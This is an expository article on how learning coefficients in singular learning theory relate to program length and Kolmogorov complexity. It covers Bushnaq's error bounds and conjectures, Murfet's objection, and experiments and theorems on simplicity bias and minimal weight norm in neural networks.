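In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers only on clean number sequences, and the models could still continue many sequences with wrong or missing entries. Their accuracy fell to 50% when 40% of the entries were corrupted. After further training on moderately corrupted sequences, it fell to 50% only when 90% were corrupted. These tests measured robustness to errors in the inputs, whereas λ measures the effect of changing the weights.

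A more direct test of whether self-repair lowers λ would estimate the LLC for the weights of the name mover heads alone, first with the backup heads' outputs allowed to change and then with those outputs held fixed. If the backup heads flatten the loss without lowering λ, the two estimates should agree when the tolerance is small enough.

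## A transformer that stores and runs a program

Like noisy codes, the weights of a network can give programs a continuous space, provided the network can store a program in some of its weights and run it with the rest. Lucius Bushnaq's *Proof idea* (2025) sketches an argument that a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior over a transformer's weights behaves much like Solomonoff induction over programs of limited length, time and memory. If the argument holds, the volume of a region of weight space would depend on the length of the program that networks in that region run.

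Bushnaq later replaced the sketch with *From SLT to AIT* and added a note that the sketch contains many mistakes. The newer post proves an error bound for learning over programs and a parallel one for learning over weights. The relationship between the two bounds is still a conjecture.

### An error bound in bits of code

The learner receives inputs one at a time and predicts a binary label for each. An unknown program μ produces the labels, possibly with randomness. The learner's hypotheses are all the bit strings of length T, run as programs that output a probability for the label. The learner assigns them equal prior probability and updates by Bayes' rule after each label.

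Let K be the length of the shortest program for μ. By the padding argument, at least a share 2^(−K) of the strings run μ. Now multiply together the learner's predictions for all N labels. For a Bayesian learner, this product equals the average over all the strings of the probability each gave to the whole sequence of labels. The copies of μ alone contribute at least 2^(−K) times the probability that μ gave. Taking minus log₂ of both sides turns probabilities into losses in bits:

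learner's total loss ≤ K + total loss of μ

If K = 1,000, the learner loses at most 1,000 bits more than μ over any number of labels. After a million labels, the extra loss averages at most 0.001 bits per label.

To make the learner computable, Bushnaq limits the universal machine to a fixed stretch of tape and stops it after t steps. This may exclude μ, since a short program can take far too long to run. But the same argument works for any program μ* that fits within the limits, even if its predictions are imperfect:

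learner's total loss ≤ K(μ*) + total loss of μ*

The bound holds for every such program, so at each N we can use the program that gives the tightest bound. Suppose a 200-bit program loses 0.01 bits per label and a 5,000-bit program loses nothing. The shorter program gives the better bound for the first 480,000 labels, and the longer one after that.

The programs must output probabilities for this to work. A program that answers only yes or no is eliminated at its first mistake. A reader of *Proof idea* pointed out that a bounded learner could then run out of programs.

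Switching to another universal machine adds the length of a translator, as it does for ordinary Kolmogorov complexity. It also increases memory by a constant factor and running time from t to order t log t.

### An error bound in weight space

For a network with D weights, let the prior be uniform over a box in which every weight has the same range. Let w* be a setting of the weights that predicts well. Another setting matches w* to tolerance ε if, for every possible input, the log₂ probability it assigns to each of the two labels is within ε of the one w* assigns. Let C be minus log₂ of the fraction of the box that the matching settings fill. C is the number of bits needed to specify w* to tolerance ε, and it replaces program length.

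The proof has the same steps. The learner's probability for the N labels is an average over the box, and matching settings make up a share 2^(−C) of it. On each label, a matching setting gives at least 2^(−ε) times the probability that w* gives. The learner's probability is therefore at least 2^(−C) · 2^(−Nε) times that of w*, so

learner's total loss ≤ C + Nε + total loss of w*

| | Programs | Weights |
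|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior over | strings of T bits | a box in D dimensions |
| A match requires | the same output on every input | log-probabilities within ε on every input |
| Share of the prior | at least 2^(−K) | 2^(−C) |
| Extra loss, in bits | at most K | at most C + Nε |

A smaller ε reduces the second term but increases C, because fewer settings match. Suppose ten weights matter and each takes log₂(1/ε) bits to specify. For a thousand labels, the best ε is about 0.014, and the extra loss is at most 61 + 14 = 75 bits. For a million labels, the best ε is a thousand times smaller and the bound rises to about 175 bits.

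Neither proof assumes anything about where the inputs come from. Watanabe's theory assumes they are independent samples from one distribution, so it can't be used to predict how a classifier trained on outdoor pictures of animals will do on indoor ones. Bushnaq's bound covers both kinds of picture, as long as some w* predicts well on both.

The bound limits only the total loss over the whole sequence, while the learner keeps updating on each new label. If two settings agree on all outdoor pictures but disagree on indoor ones, outdoor data can't distinguish them, so the learner may make most of its errors just after the pictures switch from outdoor to indoor. The bound does guarantee that it can't keep making these errors indefinitely.

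### Matching everywhere and matching on average

The volume V(ε) that defines λ includes every setting whose excess loss, averaged over the data distribution, is below ε. This condition is looser than the one for the matching set, whose settings must agree with w* on every input, including inputs that never occur in training. If w* gives the true probabilities, every setting that matches it to tolerance ε has an average excess loss of at most ε. The matching set is therefore no larger than the set that defines V(ε), and C is at least −log₂ V(ε). Early copies of *From SLT to AIT* mistakenly reverse this inequality.

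The two volumes can shrink at different rates even with no inputs. For example, a model might predict heads with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)), where w runs from −1 to 1. If the coin is fair, then w* = 0, and the log-probabilities change in proportion to w while the excess loss grows like w².

| ε = 0.01 | Range of w | Share of the prior | Cost in bits | Extra bits to halve ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
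| Log-probabilities within ε | ±0.014 | 1.4% | 6.2 | 1 |
| Average excess loss below ε | ±0.24 | 24% | 2.1 | 0.5 |

For the ten weights above, λ would be 5, and Watanabe's formula gives a loss that grows by 5 bits each time the number of labels doubles, while Bushnaq's bound grows by 10 bits. The bound grows faster because it adds the full ε for every label. If w* gives the true probabilities, errors in a matching setting's predictions partly cancel on average, and its expected extra loss is at most about 0.35ε² per label. Letting ε shrink like 1/√N then reduces the bound's growth to 5 bits.

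Requiring a match on every input has larger effects. For example, if the bump network can receive inputs up to 10, C includes the outgoing weight of the silent unit ReLU(x − 5), but λ does not.

If inputs can be arbitrarily large, C may be infinite. Suppose a model predicts with probability 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). For any w other than w*, some large x makes the two log-probabilities differ by more than ε, so only w* matches. If |x| is at most R, doubling R adds about one bit to C for this weight. *From SLT to AIT* suggests tightening the bound by leaving out inputs that the model will never see, such as images above a certain brightness. Without some such limit, there is no finite bound for a model like the one above.

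Bushnaq leaves open whether C usually grows like λ′ log₂(1/ε) for some λ′, as it does for the coin with λ′ = 1. He also asks whether the sampling methods that estimate λ could estimate C. These methods would need a way to check the worst input, which a batch of training data may not contain.

### Code in the weights

Bushnaq relates C to program length using a transformer that runs repeatedly, with its output fed back in as input. A few of its blocks simulate a universal machine with limited time and memory, and the other blocks store the code of the program the machine runs. When the program is short, much of the storage is unused, so the weights there can vary. A uniform prior over weights would then favour short programs, even though that preference isn't built into the prior.

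In the exchange below *Proof idea*, Bushnaq gives a bound for the case where some setting of the transformer computes μ exactly. The learner's extra loss, in natural-log units, is at most

f · log 2 · S + f · log 2 · (9/2 + 5d/2) · K + a constant

Here f is the number of bits per weight, S is the number of weights the simulator needs, and d is the width of the residual stream, the list of numbers each block reads and updates. Some copies of the exchange show the bracket as 92+52d, almost certainly because they lost the fraction bars.

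The factor is large. With d = 1,000 and 16-bit weights, each bit of code takes about 2,500 weights, or 40,000 bits. Bushnaq called the construction "stupidly inefficient" and thought a better one might bring the factor down to 1.

Most of the weights needed are in the neurons that hold the code. Bushnaq describes a scheme with one ReLU neuron per bit of code, where the simulator finds each bit by an attention lookup. A neuron that reads and writes all d channels of the residual stream has 2d + 1 weights, including its bias. If nearly all of them need particular values, storing one bit takes thousands of weights.

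The spare neurons also add to the bit count because, unlike padding bits, they take part in every pass. Bushnaq silences a spare neuron with a very negative bias, after which its other weights can take almost any value. But if the bias must lie in the lowest quarter of its range, each spare neuron adds two bits, and a thousand of them add 2,000 bits however short the program is.

The other weights also have to stay small enough not to overcome the bias. Suppose a neuron reads 1,000 channels with values of 1 or −1, and all weights and biases lie between −1 and 1. If the incoming weights are random, the channels' combined input typically has a magnitude of about 18, and the bias can cancel at most 1 of that.

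These restrictions on spare neurons affect C but not λ, because a condition such as "the bias is below −0.5" removes the same fraction of the volume at every tolerance, as with the silent units in the bump network.

*From SLT to AIT* and its comments describe two ways to reach a factor of 1. One is to pack code into every bit of every weight outside the simulator, which Bushnaq expects to be even harder than his own attempt. The other is to store code inefficiently but leave all the remaining bits free to vary. Known kinds of redundancy, such as linearly dependent features, don't provide enough freedom for this.

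### The two conjectures

*From SLT to AIT* states the missing links as two conjectures, one for each direction.

Conjecture 1 is that a bounded learner over programs predicts almost as well as any setting w* of a network, provided the universal machine has enough time and memory to simulate the network. The learner's total loss would be at most the total loss of w*, plus C, plus the length of a description of the network's architecture, plus N times the sum of ε and a rounding tolerance. Bushnaq thinks something like this is true because a program can simulate any architecture to a chosen numerical precision.

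Conjecture 2 is that a learner over weights predicts almost as well as any program μ* that runs on the bounded machine. The learner's total loss would be at most the total loss of μ* plus K(μ*), Nε, and the description length of the universal machine in the network's weights. The inefficient storage matters because K(μ*) has a factor of exactly 1 in this bound.

If both were true, replacing programs with networks would be almost like changing programming languages. The difference is the terms that grow with N, which do not arise when one universal machine simulates another.

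Bushnaq thinks Conjecture 2 is probably false for arbitrary architectures. He defines a network as any rule that assigns a function to each setting of some real parameters, so a family of polynomials counts as a network. Because a quadratic in the inputs can't run a stored program, there is no reason to expect a uniform prior over its coefficients to favour functions with short programs.

He first thought an architecture only needed to be able to simulate a bounded universal machine. Recurrent networks can do this, and so can transformers that write out intermediate steps and read them back. But his attempt at a proof for transformers kept producing a factor above 1, and he had not tried a proof for recurrent networks. He leaves open whether a better construction would solve the problem or the architecture needs some further property.

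### Loops and circuits

Recurrence lets the network use the same weights many times. In a plain stack of layers, each layer has its own weights and acts once, so a program that repeats a step a thousand times needs many copies of the step, each with its own constraints on the weights. According to *Proof idea*, λ in networks without recurrence should therefore be closer to circuit size, the number of logic gates in the smallest fixed circuit that computes the function.

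A program that adds two binary numbers works through the columns from right to left, carrying a digit when necessary, and its length hardly depends on how many columns there are. The textbook circuit for addition has five gates per column, so it needs 320 gates for 64-digit numbers and 640 for 128-digit ones. A recurrent network can apply the same five gates to each column in turn, with some extra weights to track its position.

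A small circuit always gives a fairly short program, because the program can list the gates and their connections and then evaluate them. The reverse is not always true, because unrolling a short program can produce a circuit that grows with the program's running time, which K does not measure. The zigzag and the identity matrix had high λ and short programs for a similar reason.

In this comparison, a language model that answers in a single pass belongs with circuits. It is recurrent only if it generates intermediate text and reads it back, or if its architecture applies the same block repeatedly.

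### Murfet's objection

Murfet doubted that the sketch would connect K to λ at all. In the comments on *Proof idea*, he points out that for any prior over a countable list of hypotheses, a Bayesian learner's extra loss is at most minus the logarithm of the prior weight on the true hypothesis. K appears only if one chooses weights such as 2^(−K), as Solomonoff induction does.

In a continuous model the prior matters less. For a regular model with d parameters, the bound is

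−log φ(w₀) + (d/2) log(n/2π) + a term for the curvature at w₀

where φ(w₀) is the prior density at the true parameters. If program length enters through the prior, it affects only the first term, which stays the same as n grows. In a singular model λ replaces d/2, and λ also depends on what is true. Murfet saw no reason to care mainly about the constant term when the growing term carries information of its own.

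One could object that weights in practice have finite precision, so there are only finitely many possible settings. Murfet accepts that with enough data, the gaps between neighbouring values would affect the posterior. With less data, he argues, the continuous theory can still be a good description, much as differential equations describe sound in a solid made of atoms. If the set of settings is treated as finite, there is no λ to compare with K.

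Bushnaq replied that his construction uses a uniform prior over weights and does not put K in by hand. Short programs get more prior probability because they leave more storage unused. K also does not stay in the constant term, because it is multiplied by f, the number of bits per weight. For continuous weights, he expected (log n)/2 to replace f · log 2. This is plausible because n samples determine an ordinary weight to within about 1/√n, and specifying a weight that precisely takes about (log₂ n)/2 bits.

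With that substitution, the coefficient of log n gives a bound on λ:

λ ≤ ½ · [S + (9/2 + 5d/2) · K]

The bracket is the number of weights that the simulator and the stored code use, so this is the usual half a unit per effective weight. By the same estimate, a network with f-bit weights stops behaving like one with continuous weights at very roughly 4^f samples, which is about 65,000 for 8-bit weights and more than four billion for 16-bit weights.

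Murfet accepted the explanation but said the construction supports only an upper bound, λ ≤ K. He found it a bit misleading that the sketch had called λ "(sort of)" related to program length for recurrent networks. Bushnaq agreed, but added that the inequality needs an offset for the simulator and that K needs a constant factor, which he expected to be at least 1/2. He said the exact relation to λ was the part of the argument he was least confident about.

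The inequality resembles Murfet's earlier theorem on noisy codes. For a transformer of fixed width, it would bound λ in terms of K, however many spare storage blocks the network has. Its limitation is also similar, because a wider residual stream increases the bound, just as extra states and symbols did for Turing machines.

### Why λ can be lower than program length

A transformer can compute a function without simulating a universal machine, and a direct solution may have a much lower λ than the simulation. Bushnaq compares the simulation to a program translated from one language into another. The translation shows that a program of that length exists in the second language, but a program written directly in that language is usually shorter.

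Even a stored program can have a λ well below its length. Murfet mentions error correction as one way this can happen. Bushnaq points out that a single continuous weight can in principle hold any number of bits in its digits. If the simulator could read those digits, a million-bit program stored this way would add only 1/2 to λ, just as the matrix entry with a million random digits does.

The million bits would still have to appear somewhere, and a calculation by Murfet shows where. Suppose we already have a setting θ₀ with excess loss below ε and want to refine it until the loss is below a smaller tolerance η. Each halving of the tolerance costs about λ bits, so

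K(refined weights, given θ₀) ≤ λ · log₂(ε/η), approximately

With λ = 10, going from 0.01 to 0.000001 takes about 13 halvings, or 133 bits. But the calculation deliberately leaves out the bits needed to describe θ₀. For the program packed into one weight, almost all of the million bits go into finding θ₀, and each further halving takes only half a bit. The program's length is therefore in the constant term, as Murfet had said it would be, and a low λ doesn't guarantee a short program.

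### Results since the exchange

A result similar to Conjecture 1 has now been proved. Troiani and Murfet show that, for every string of data, −log M exceeds the free energy by at most a constant, where M is the Solomonoff distribution. Bushnaq's argument bounds the free energy by C + Nε plus the loss of w*, so combining the two gives the same kind of inequality as Conjecture 1. The rounding term that grows with N disappears because Troiani and Murfet's machine uses finer approximations as more data arrive. Their theorem requires a computable model whose probabilities stay above a fixed positive number. It also concerns a universal machine with no limit on time or memory, and data without separate inputs, so it doesn't settle the bounded version.

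Conjecture 2 has neither a proof nor a general refutation for recurrent architectures, but *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) gives a detailed construction of a transformer that stores and runs any program. The transformer applies one block repeatedly, and its context, which grows by one position per step, serves as the machine's tape. Two attention heads fetch the state of the neighbouring squares, and a hidden layer computes the next move. Like the earlier constructions that Bushnaq complained about, this construction uses attention that selects only the highest-scoring positions, whereas ordinary transformers spread attention smoothly.

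Musat stores the code in the pattern of zero and non-zero entries of a weight matrix. This keeps the number of non-zero weights small, which matters for his results on weight norm, but it doesn't make the matching region large. For a million-bit program, his formulas give a matrix of about 6.3 million entries, about 375,000 of them non-zero. The circuit that reads the matrix would treat a positive value in place of a zero as part of the code. Each zero can therefore vary over only about half its range, so specifying it takes about one bit. Under a uniform prior, the zeros alone take nearly six million bits, so this storage scheme also has a factor well above 1.

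Musat also gives a partial negative result about priors that sample every weight independently from the same distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights stays finite as the network grows, almost every network produces no output, because a working network needs non-zero weights that connect to one another, and a few weights scattered over a huge network almost never do. If the expected number grows without limit, networks with a small weight norm become vanishingly rare.

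A uniform prior over weights is of the second kind. Musat's result doesn't rule out Conjecture 2 for such priors, because a network can have a large norm and still compute something simple if its extra weights are harmless. He leaves open whether they give a reasonable distribution over programs.

A different approach is to design the prior. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that transformers have description-length objectives that achieve optimal compression up to an additive constant as the resource limits increase. An additive constant corresponds to the factor of 1 that Bushnaq could not reach. The paper also warns that such objectives may be hard to optimise in practice. Musat explains that this line of work chooses a prior that depends on the algorithmic complexity of the function the weights compute, whereas Conjecture 2 requires the preference for short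 programs to come from the architecture under a uniform prior.

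## Networks with random weights and networks with small weights

Conjecture 2 is about how much of weight space short programs occupy. One can investigate this directly by drawing a network's weights at random many times and recording which functions it computes. The parameter-function map assigns to each weight setting the function that the network computes. The probability P(f) that random weights compute f is the share of weight space that this map sends to f.

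A second approach is to find the smallest weights that compute f and compare their size with K. The two approaches can give different results, because a function can have one setting with very small weights and still occupy a negligible volume of weight space.

### Why common outputs have short programs

Any computable map from n-bit strings to outputs produces each output x from some share P(x) of the 2^n strings. A program that contains the map and n can run the map on every string, tabulate the outputs with their probabilities, and assign each output a code word. A standard method gives x a code word of about 1 − log₂ P(x) bits. The program and this code word together specify x. If one string in 1,024 produces x, specifying x takes about 11 bits beyond the program, however complicated x looks.

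From this argument, Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derive the bound

P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x | map, n) + a constant)

where K(x | map, n) is the length of the shortest program for x when the map and n come free. If the map has a much shorter description than a typical output, including it hardly changes the total, and K(x) can replace the conditional version. Neural networks seem to qualify, because a few lines describe an architecture. The random weights, however many there are, are inputs to the map and not part of it.

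Since K is uncomputable, Dingle and colleagues replace it with an estimate K̃ based on a compression algorithm:

P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b)

The constants a and b depend on the map but not on x. Dividing the logarithm of the number of outputs by the largest K̃ among them gives a rough value for a, typically between 0.1 and 10. The default value for b is zero.

The bound can fail if the map is complicated. One of their examples multiplies the input by a random 32 × 32 matrix. Some outputs are far more common than others, but the common ones aren't simple, because the matrix contains about a thousand random entries. When they used a matrix with a short description, the common outputs were simple. The complexity estimate K̃ can also be too high. A short program can generate the digits of π, for example, but a compression algorithm can't shorten them, so the practical bound doesn't cover maps that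 produce many such outputs.

For networks, the bound resembles the guarantee from λ to K, with volume in place of λ. If a function fills a share 2^(−C) of weight space, its K is at most C plus the length of a description of the architecture and a constant. But the bound doesn't show that any function is common. Choosing uniformly at random among the 2^128 strings of 128 bits also satisfies it, because the K of each string is not much more than 128 bits.

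### A proof that one network is biased

The simplest network, a perceptron without a threshold, provably has a bias. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Let each of its n inputs be 0 or 1, and let t be the number of the 2^n input combinations for which it outputs 1. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) prove in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that t is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2^n − 1, provided that flipping the sign of any weight does not change the distribution from which the weights are sampled.

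Two inputs are enough to see why. Suppose the weights have sizes 1 and 2. There are four equally likely ways to choose their signs:

| Weights | Combinations with output 1 | t |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 10, 01, 11 | 3 |
| −1, 2 | 01, 11 | 2 |
| 1, −2 | 10 | 1 |
| −1, −2 | none | 0 |

The proof shows that, whatever the sizes of the weights, each choice of signs gives a different t.

With seven inputs, each value of t has probability 1/128. Only the function that always returns 0 has t = 0, so random weights compute it once in 128 draws on average. A uniform draw from all 2^128 Boolean functions of seven inputs would almost never select it. Seven functions have t = 1, and they share a probability of 1/128.

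This bias favours functions that give nearly the same answer everywhere, which only roughly amounts to favouring short programs. The function that copies its last input has a very short program, but it returns 1 for exactly half of the input combinations. In samples of seven-input perceptrons, functions as regular as this were the most common of those with t = 64, but were much rarer than the most common functions overall. Adding ReLU layers to very wide networks strengthens the preference for unbalanced functions.

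### Sampling networks with seven inputs

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) ran the first large experiments, in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They sampled slightly bigger networks, with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. They wrote each function as a string of 128 bits, one for each input combination. In place of K they used Lempel–Ziv complexity, which roughly counts how many new patterns appear when the string is read from left to right.

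All the high-probability functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. Probability also correlated with the size of the smallest Boolean formula for the function and with two measures of how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. The choice of weight distribution made little difference.

The probabilities followed Zipf's law, in which the function of rank r has a probability proportional to 1/r. For 2^128 functions, the law gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1% and the thousandth about 0.001%. A 2^(−K) distribution, where K is a function's complexity, would produce a similar curve. Roughly 2^K functions have complexity up to K, so the function of rank r has a complexity of about log₂ r and a probability of about 1/r.

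Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated from this curve that P(f) spans 39 orders of magnitude. Their largest sample had 10 billion weight settings, so it could cover only the top ten orders of magnitude, and the rest is extrapolated. In a larger test, they sampled a four-layer convolutional network on 1,000 photographs and again found that the more probable labellings were simpler. But this time they measured simplicity by how easily small changes to an image alter its label, which is less closely related to program length.

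These experiments measure a volume, not λ. Because the output is rounded to 0 or 1, small changes to the weights usually leave the function unchanged. If the loss counts wrong answers, V(ε) stops shrinking as ε decreases once it reaches the volume of the weights that compute the target. So λ is zero for every function with positive probability, and functions differ only in that final volume. The logarithm of this volume belongs to the constant term of the free energy, which also contains the length of a program packed into one weight.

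### Weakening the preference for simplicity

The early experiments couldn't show that simplicity bias causes networks to generalise well, because ReLU networks have much the same bias however one draws the weights. This is partly because multiplying every weight in a ReLU network without bias terms by the same positive number doesn't change the sign of its output. In tanh networks, by contrast, large weights push the units towards the flat ends of the tanh curve. As the weights grow, these networks enter what physicists call a chaotic regime, in which similar inputs lead to very different outputs.

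In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) used this to vary the bias. Their tanh networks had seven binary inputs and ten layers of width 40. They drew 100 million weight settings at each of several standard deviations of the weights, σ_w, from 1 to 8. They again used Lempel–Ziv complexity.

At σ_w = 1, simple functions as a group appeared about as often as complex ones. Each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of functions, so it must also roughly halve the probability of each one, as in a 2^(−K) distribution. At σ_w = 8, complex functions dominated the sample. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were still 10^25, or about 2^83, times as likely as the average function. There are 2^128 functions, so the average probability is 2^(−128), and the simplest function had a probability of about 2^(−45), far too low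 to appear in 100 million draws.

This difference affected what the networks learned. Mingard and colleagues trained each network on 64 of the 128 input combinations until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit such a training set. For simple targets, the network with σ_w = 1 made far fewer test errors. It typically learned functions simpler than the target, while the network with σ_w = 8 typically learned more complex ones. Both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that chose at random among all the functions that fit the data did no better than chance.

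These networks learned by stochastic gradient descent, not random sampling. The 2023 preprint of the same study finds that both methods reach particular functions with similar probabilities in the seven-input system. It also cites earlier work that found the same, to a first approximation, for many datasets and architectures. This is some evidence that volume matters for ordinary training, though it concerns the volume of functions, not λ.

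The bias can also disappear. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), covers chaotic tanh networks of infinite depth, for which every Boolean function is equally likely. Such a network has a short description and satisfies the upper bound, but it has no bias toward short programs. A simple architecture with many weights therefore doesn't guarantee a bias toward simplicity.

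### Simple functions that are rare

For a universal machine, any output x with a short program has a high probability. P(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)), because the shortest program for x contributes one term to Solomonoff's sum. Leonid Levin proved an upper bound that differs from this lower bound by only a constant factor. Most other maps have only the upper bound, because they can't run whatever program is shortest.

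The perceptron is an extreme example. A few symbols of code can test whether two bits differ, but no perceptron can compute this function, so random weights produce it with probability zero.

Less extreme cases occur in biology. The letters of an RNA molecule determine how it folds. Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020) compare two folded shapes of 15-letter RNA molecules in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*. Both shapes are symmetric and have the same estimated complexity, 21.4 bits, but random sequences produce one about 560 times as often as the other. The rarer shape contains several isolated bonds, which are physically hard to form, and only highly ordered sequences produce it.

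Dingle and colleagues show that such order is necessary. One can describe any input by naming its output x and then giving the input's position in the list of all inputs that produce x. That list has 2^n · P(x) entries, so up to a constant,

K(input) ≤ K(x) + n + log₂ P(x)

If P(x) is Δ bits below its ceiling, meaning that P(x) = 2^(−K(x) − Δ), then every input that produces x has a description at least Δ bits shorter than n. Few inputs have descriptions that short, so the total probability of all outputs at least Δ bits below the ceiling is at most about 2^(1−Δ), again up to a constant factor. For Δ = 10, this bound is about one draw in 500.

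For example, when the 100 × 100 matrices A and B in the earlier linear networks compute the identity, B must be the inverse of A, so a program can compress any such weights by calculating half of them from the other half. When A and B compute a random full-rank matrix, the program can still calculate B from A, but it also needs the target, which takes as many bits as B. At a fixed precision, both targets impose 10,000 constraints on the weights, and random weights satisfy either set about equally rarely. Complexity explains why the random matrix is rare, but it can't explain why the identity is, since the identity has a short program.

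Random sampling will therefore almost always produce functions close to the ceiling, which makes the correlation between probability and simplicity look stronger than it would across all functions. Dingle and colleagues confirmed this pattern for several maps, including the two-layer network from the 2018 experiments. An engineer who wants a network to learn a specific rule can't assume that rule is one of the common ones, because a short program doesn't guarantee a large volume for every function, even though exceptions rarely appear in a sample.

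### The smallest weights that compute a function

The second approach is to look for a single solution with small weights, regardless of volume. Engineers often train networks with weight decay, which favours such solutions by shrinking the weights slightly at each step. Musat proves that, in a looped transformer, the smallest weights that compute a function are closely related to the shortest program for that function.

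The theorem requires every weight to be a whole-number multiple of a fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum. Choose a power p of at least 1, and let N(f) be the smallest possible sum of |w/δ|^p over all the weights of a looped transformer that computes f. For p = 2, N is the squared length of the weight vector, measured in steps of δ. Then, for functions that return an answer on every input,

N(f) ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

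and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The result holds for every p, because a zero weight adds nothing to the sum and a weight of ±δ adds exactly 1. N is therefore never less than the number of non-zero weights, and the most economical networks use almost only weights of size δ.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Suppose a network has k non-zero weights. Neurons whose incoming weights are all zero do nothing, so removing them leaves at most about k neurons. A program can then list the non-zero weights and simulate the network. Stating which neuron each weight comes from takes about log₂ k bits per weight, and everything else takes a number of bits proportional to N. So K(f) is at most about N log₂ N, and no network for f can have an N much smaller than K(f)/log₂ K(f).

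The other half of the proof turns a program into a network. A weight's position can hold more bits than its value, which can hold only a fixed number. For example, a single non-zero entry in a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a million possible positions, so it can carry about 20 bits. With the storage scheme described earlier, a program of n bits takes about n/log₂ n entries of size δ. For long programs, the circuits that read and run the program add a negligible amount to N. The two bounds match because each non-zero weight holds about as many bits as the first half of the proof needs to describe it.

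They meet slowly, however. The formulas in the proof give the following numbers of non-zero entries for the stored program alone.

| Program length in bits | K/log₂ K | Entries in Musat's construction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 50,000 | 375,000 | 7.5 |
| One billion | 33 million | 97 million | 2.9 |
| One trillion | 25 billion | 54 billion | 2.1 |

Choosing the matrix size more carefully would reduce the number of entries for short programs, but the theorem guarantees nothing about the ratio at any particular length.

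Musat also shows that if the strength of weight decay grows in the right proportion to the logarithm of the total description length, the best possible solution compresses the data almost as well as the best choice under a 2^(−K) prior. This result applies only to the best possible solution, and Musat doesn't analyse whether gradient descent finds it.

The architecture determines which kind of simplicity small weights measure. Musat describes a similar theorem by Jacot (2025) for residual networks, which have skip connections but no loops. The theorem gives upper and lower bounds relating the smallest weight norm that approximates a function to the size of the smallest circuit that approximates it. This matches the earlier expectation that networks without recurrence track circuit size.

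In his thesis, Mingard studies a still more restricted network with discrete weights, where the minimum norm corresponds to the shortest formula in disjunctive normal form (an OR of ANDs). Testing whether an odd number of seven inputs are 1 takes 64 ANDs of seven terms each in this form, although a program can do it with a short loop. These networks tend to compute functions with short formulas when their weights are random, and weight decay strengthens this tendency. Small weights therefore indicate a short program only when the network can run loops.

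### One small solution among many large ones

A 2^(−K) prior gives the shortest program a fixed share of the probability, but a prior over small random weights gives no such share to the most economical setting of the weights. Suppose each weight is independently −δ, 0 or δ with equal probability. Every setting of a million weights then has probability 3^(−1,000,000), however economical it is. A function with a short program is therefore likely only if a huge number of settings compute it, which requires most of the extra non-zero weights to be harmless.

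Musat's negative result about priors, mentioned earlier, rules out favouring small solutions in very large looped transformers by making most weights zero. Its proof also shows how quickly this approach fails. Suppose d weights are drawn independently from one distribution, and let μ be the expected number that are non-zero.

Suppose first that μ stays finite as d grows. The network can produce output only if some internal channel has a non-zero weight leading in and another leading to the output. There are at most d pairs of weights that could do this, and both weights in a pair are non-zero with probability (μ/d)². The chance that the network produces any output on any input is therefore at most μ²/d. With μ = 100, that is 1% for a million weights and 0.001% for a billion.

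If μ instead grows without limit, the number of non-zero weights stays close to its average, μ. The chance that it is half of μ or less is at most 4/μ, which is 0.4% when μ is 1,000, and the true chance is far lower. Each non-zero weight adds at least 1 to N, so almost no sampled network has a small norm.

So the smallest solution can match the shortest program even when random sampling almost never finds it. Networks with many non-zero weights might still favour short programs, and the Boolean experiments make this plausible, at least for networks without loops. Nearly all the weights in those experiments came from continuous distributions, so none of these was exactly zero, but simple functions were still common. In the ReLU networks the overall size of the weights hardly mattered, so small weights can't have been the cause.

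We also can't define a prior directly from the norm by giving each function f a probability proportional to β^(−N(f)), where N(f) is its norm and β is fixed. By the theorem, there are roughly 2^(N log₂ N) functions with norm up to N, which is about 2^(10,000) for N = 1,000 and 2^(20,000,000) for N = 1,000,000. With β = 2^10, the penalty balances the number of functions at N = 1,000, but at N = 1,000,000 it is only 2^(−10,000,000), so the total grows without limit and the probabilities can't sum to 1. With a larger β, the same problem appears at a larger N. The penalty per unit of norm has to grow with the logarithm of the complexity, which is also why the strength of weight decay in Musat's result has to depend on the task.

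### Whether finding the bias justifies it

Even if random weights favour short programs, that doesn't mean a learner should. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues that every practical learning method has to make restrictive assumptions about the world. In Bayesian terms, those assumptions are in the prior. Discovering that a network's prior favours simple functions identifies an assumption built into the network, but gives no reason to believe it.

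The experiments illustrate Sterkenburg's point, since biased networks did well on simple targets and badly on complex ones. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that their learners would all do equally badly averaged over every possible target. They explain the success of neural networks by a match between the bias and the structure of real data, and do not claim that simplicity must work everywhere. Sterkenburg grants that this match is interesting and possibly significant. He objects mainly to the further suggestion that Solomonoff's theory could complete the explanation.

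He gives two reasons for doubting it. First, Solomonoff's predictor succeeds because it assigns at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any computable predictor assigns. One can construct the same class of predictors without giving short programs a special role, so it is unclear what simplicity contributes. Second, a computable approximation lacks this guarantee. Any computable predictor also counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's for a suitable choice of universal machine, so describing a network as such an approximation adds little.

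In defence of using Lempel–Ziv complexity, one can point out that Valle Pérez and colleagues found similar correlations with several other measures, none of which they chose to fit neural networks. This makes it less likely that the result is an artefact of one compression algorithm. But they also note that the measures detect different regularities, and that it is an open question which measure best captures the regularities of the real world.

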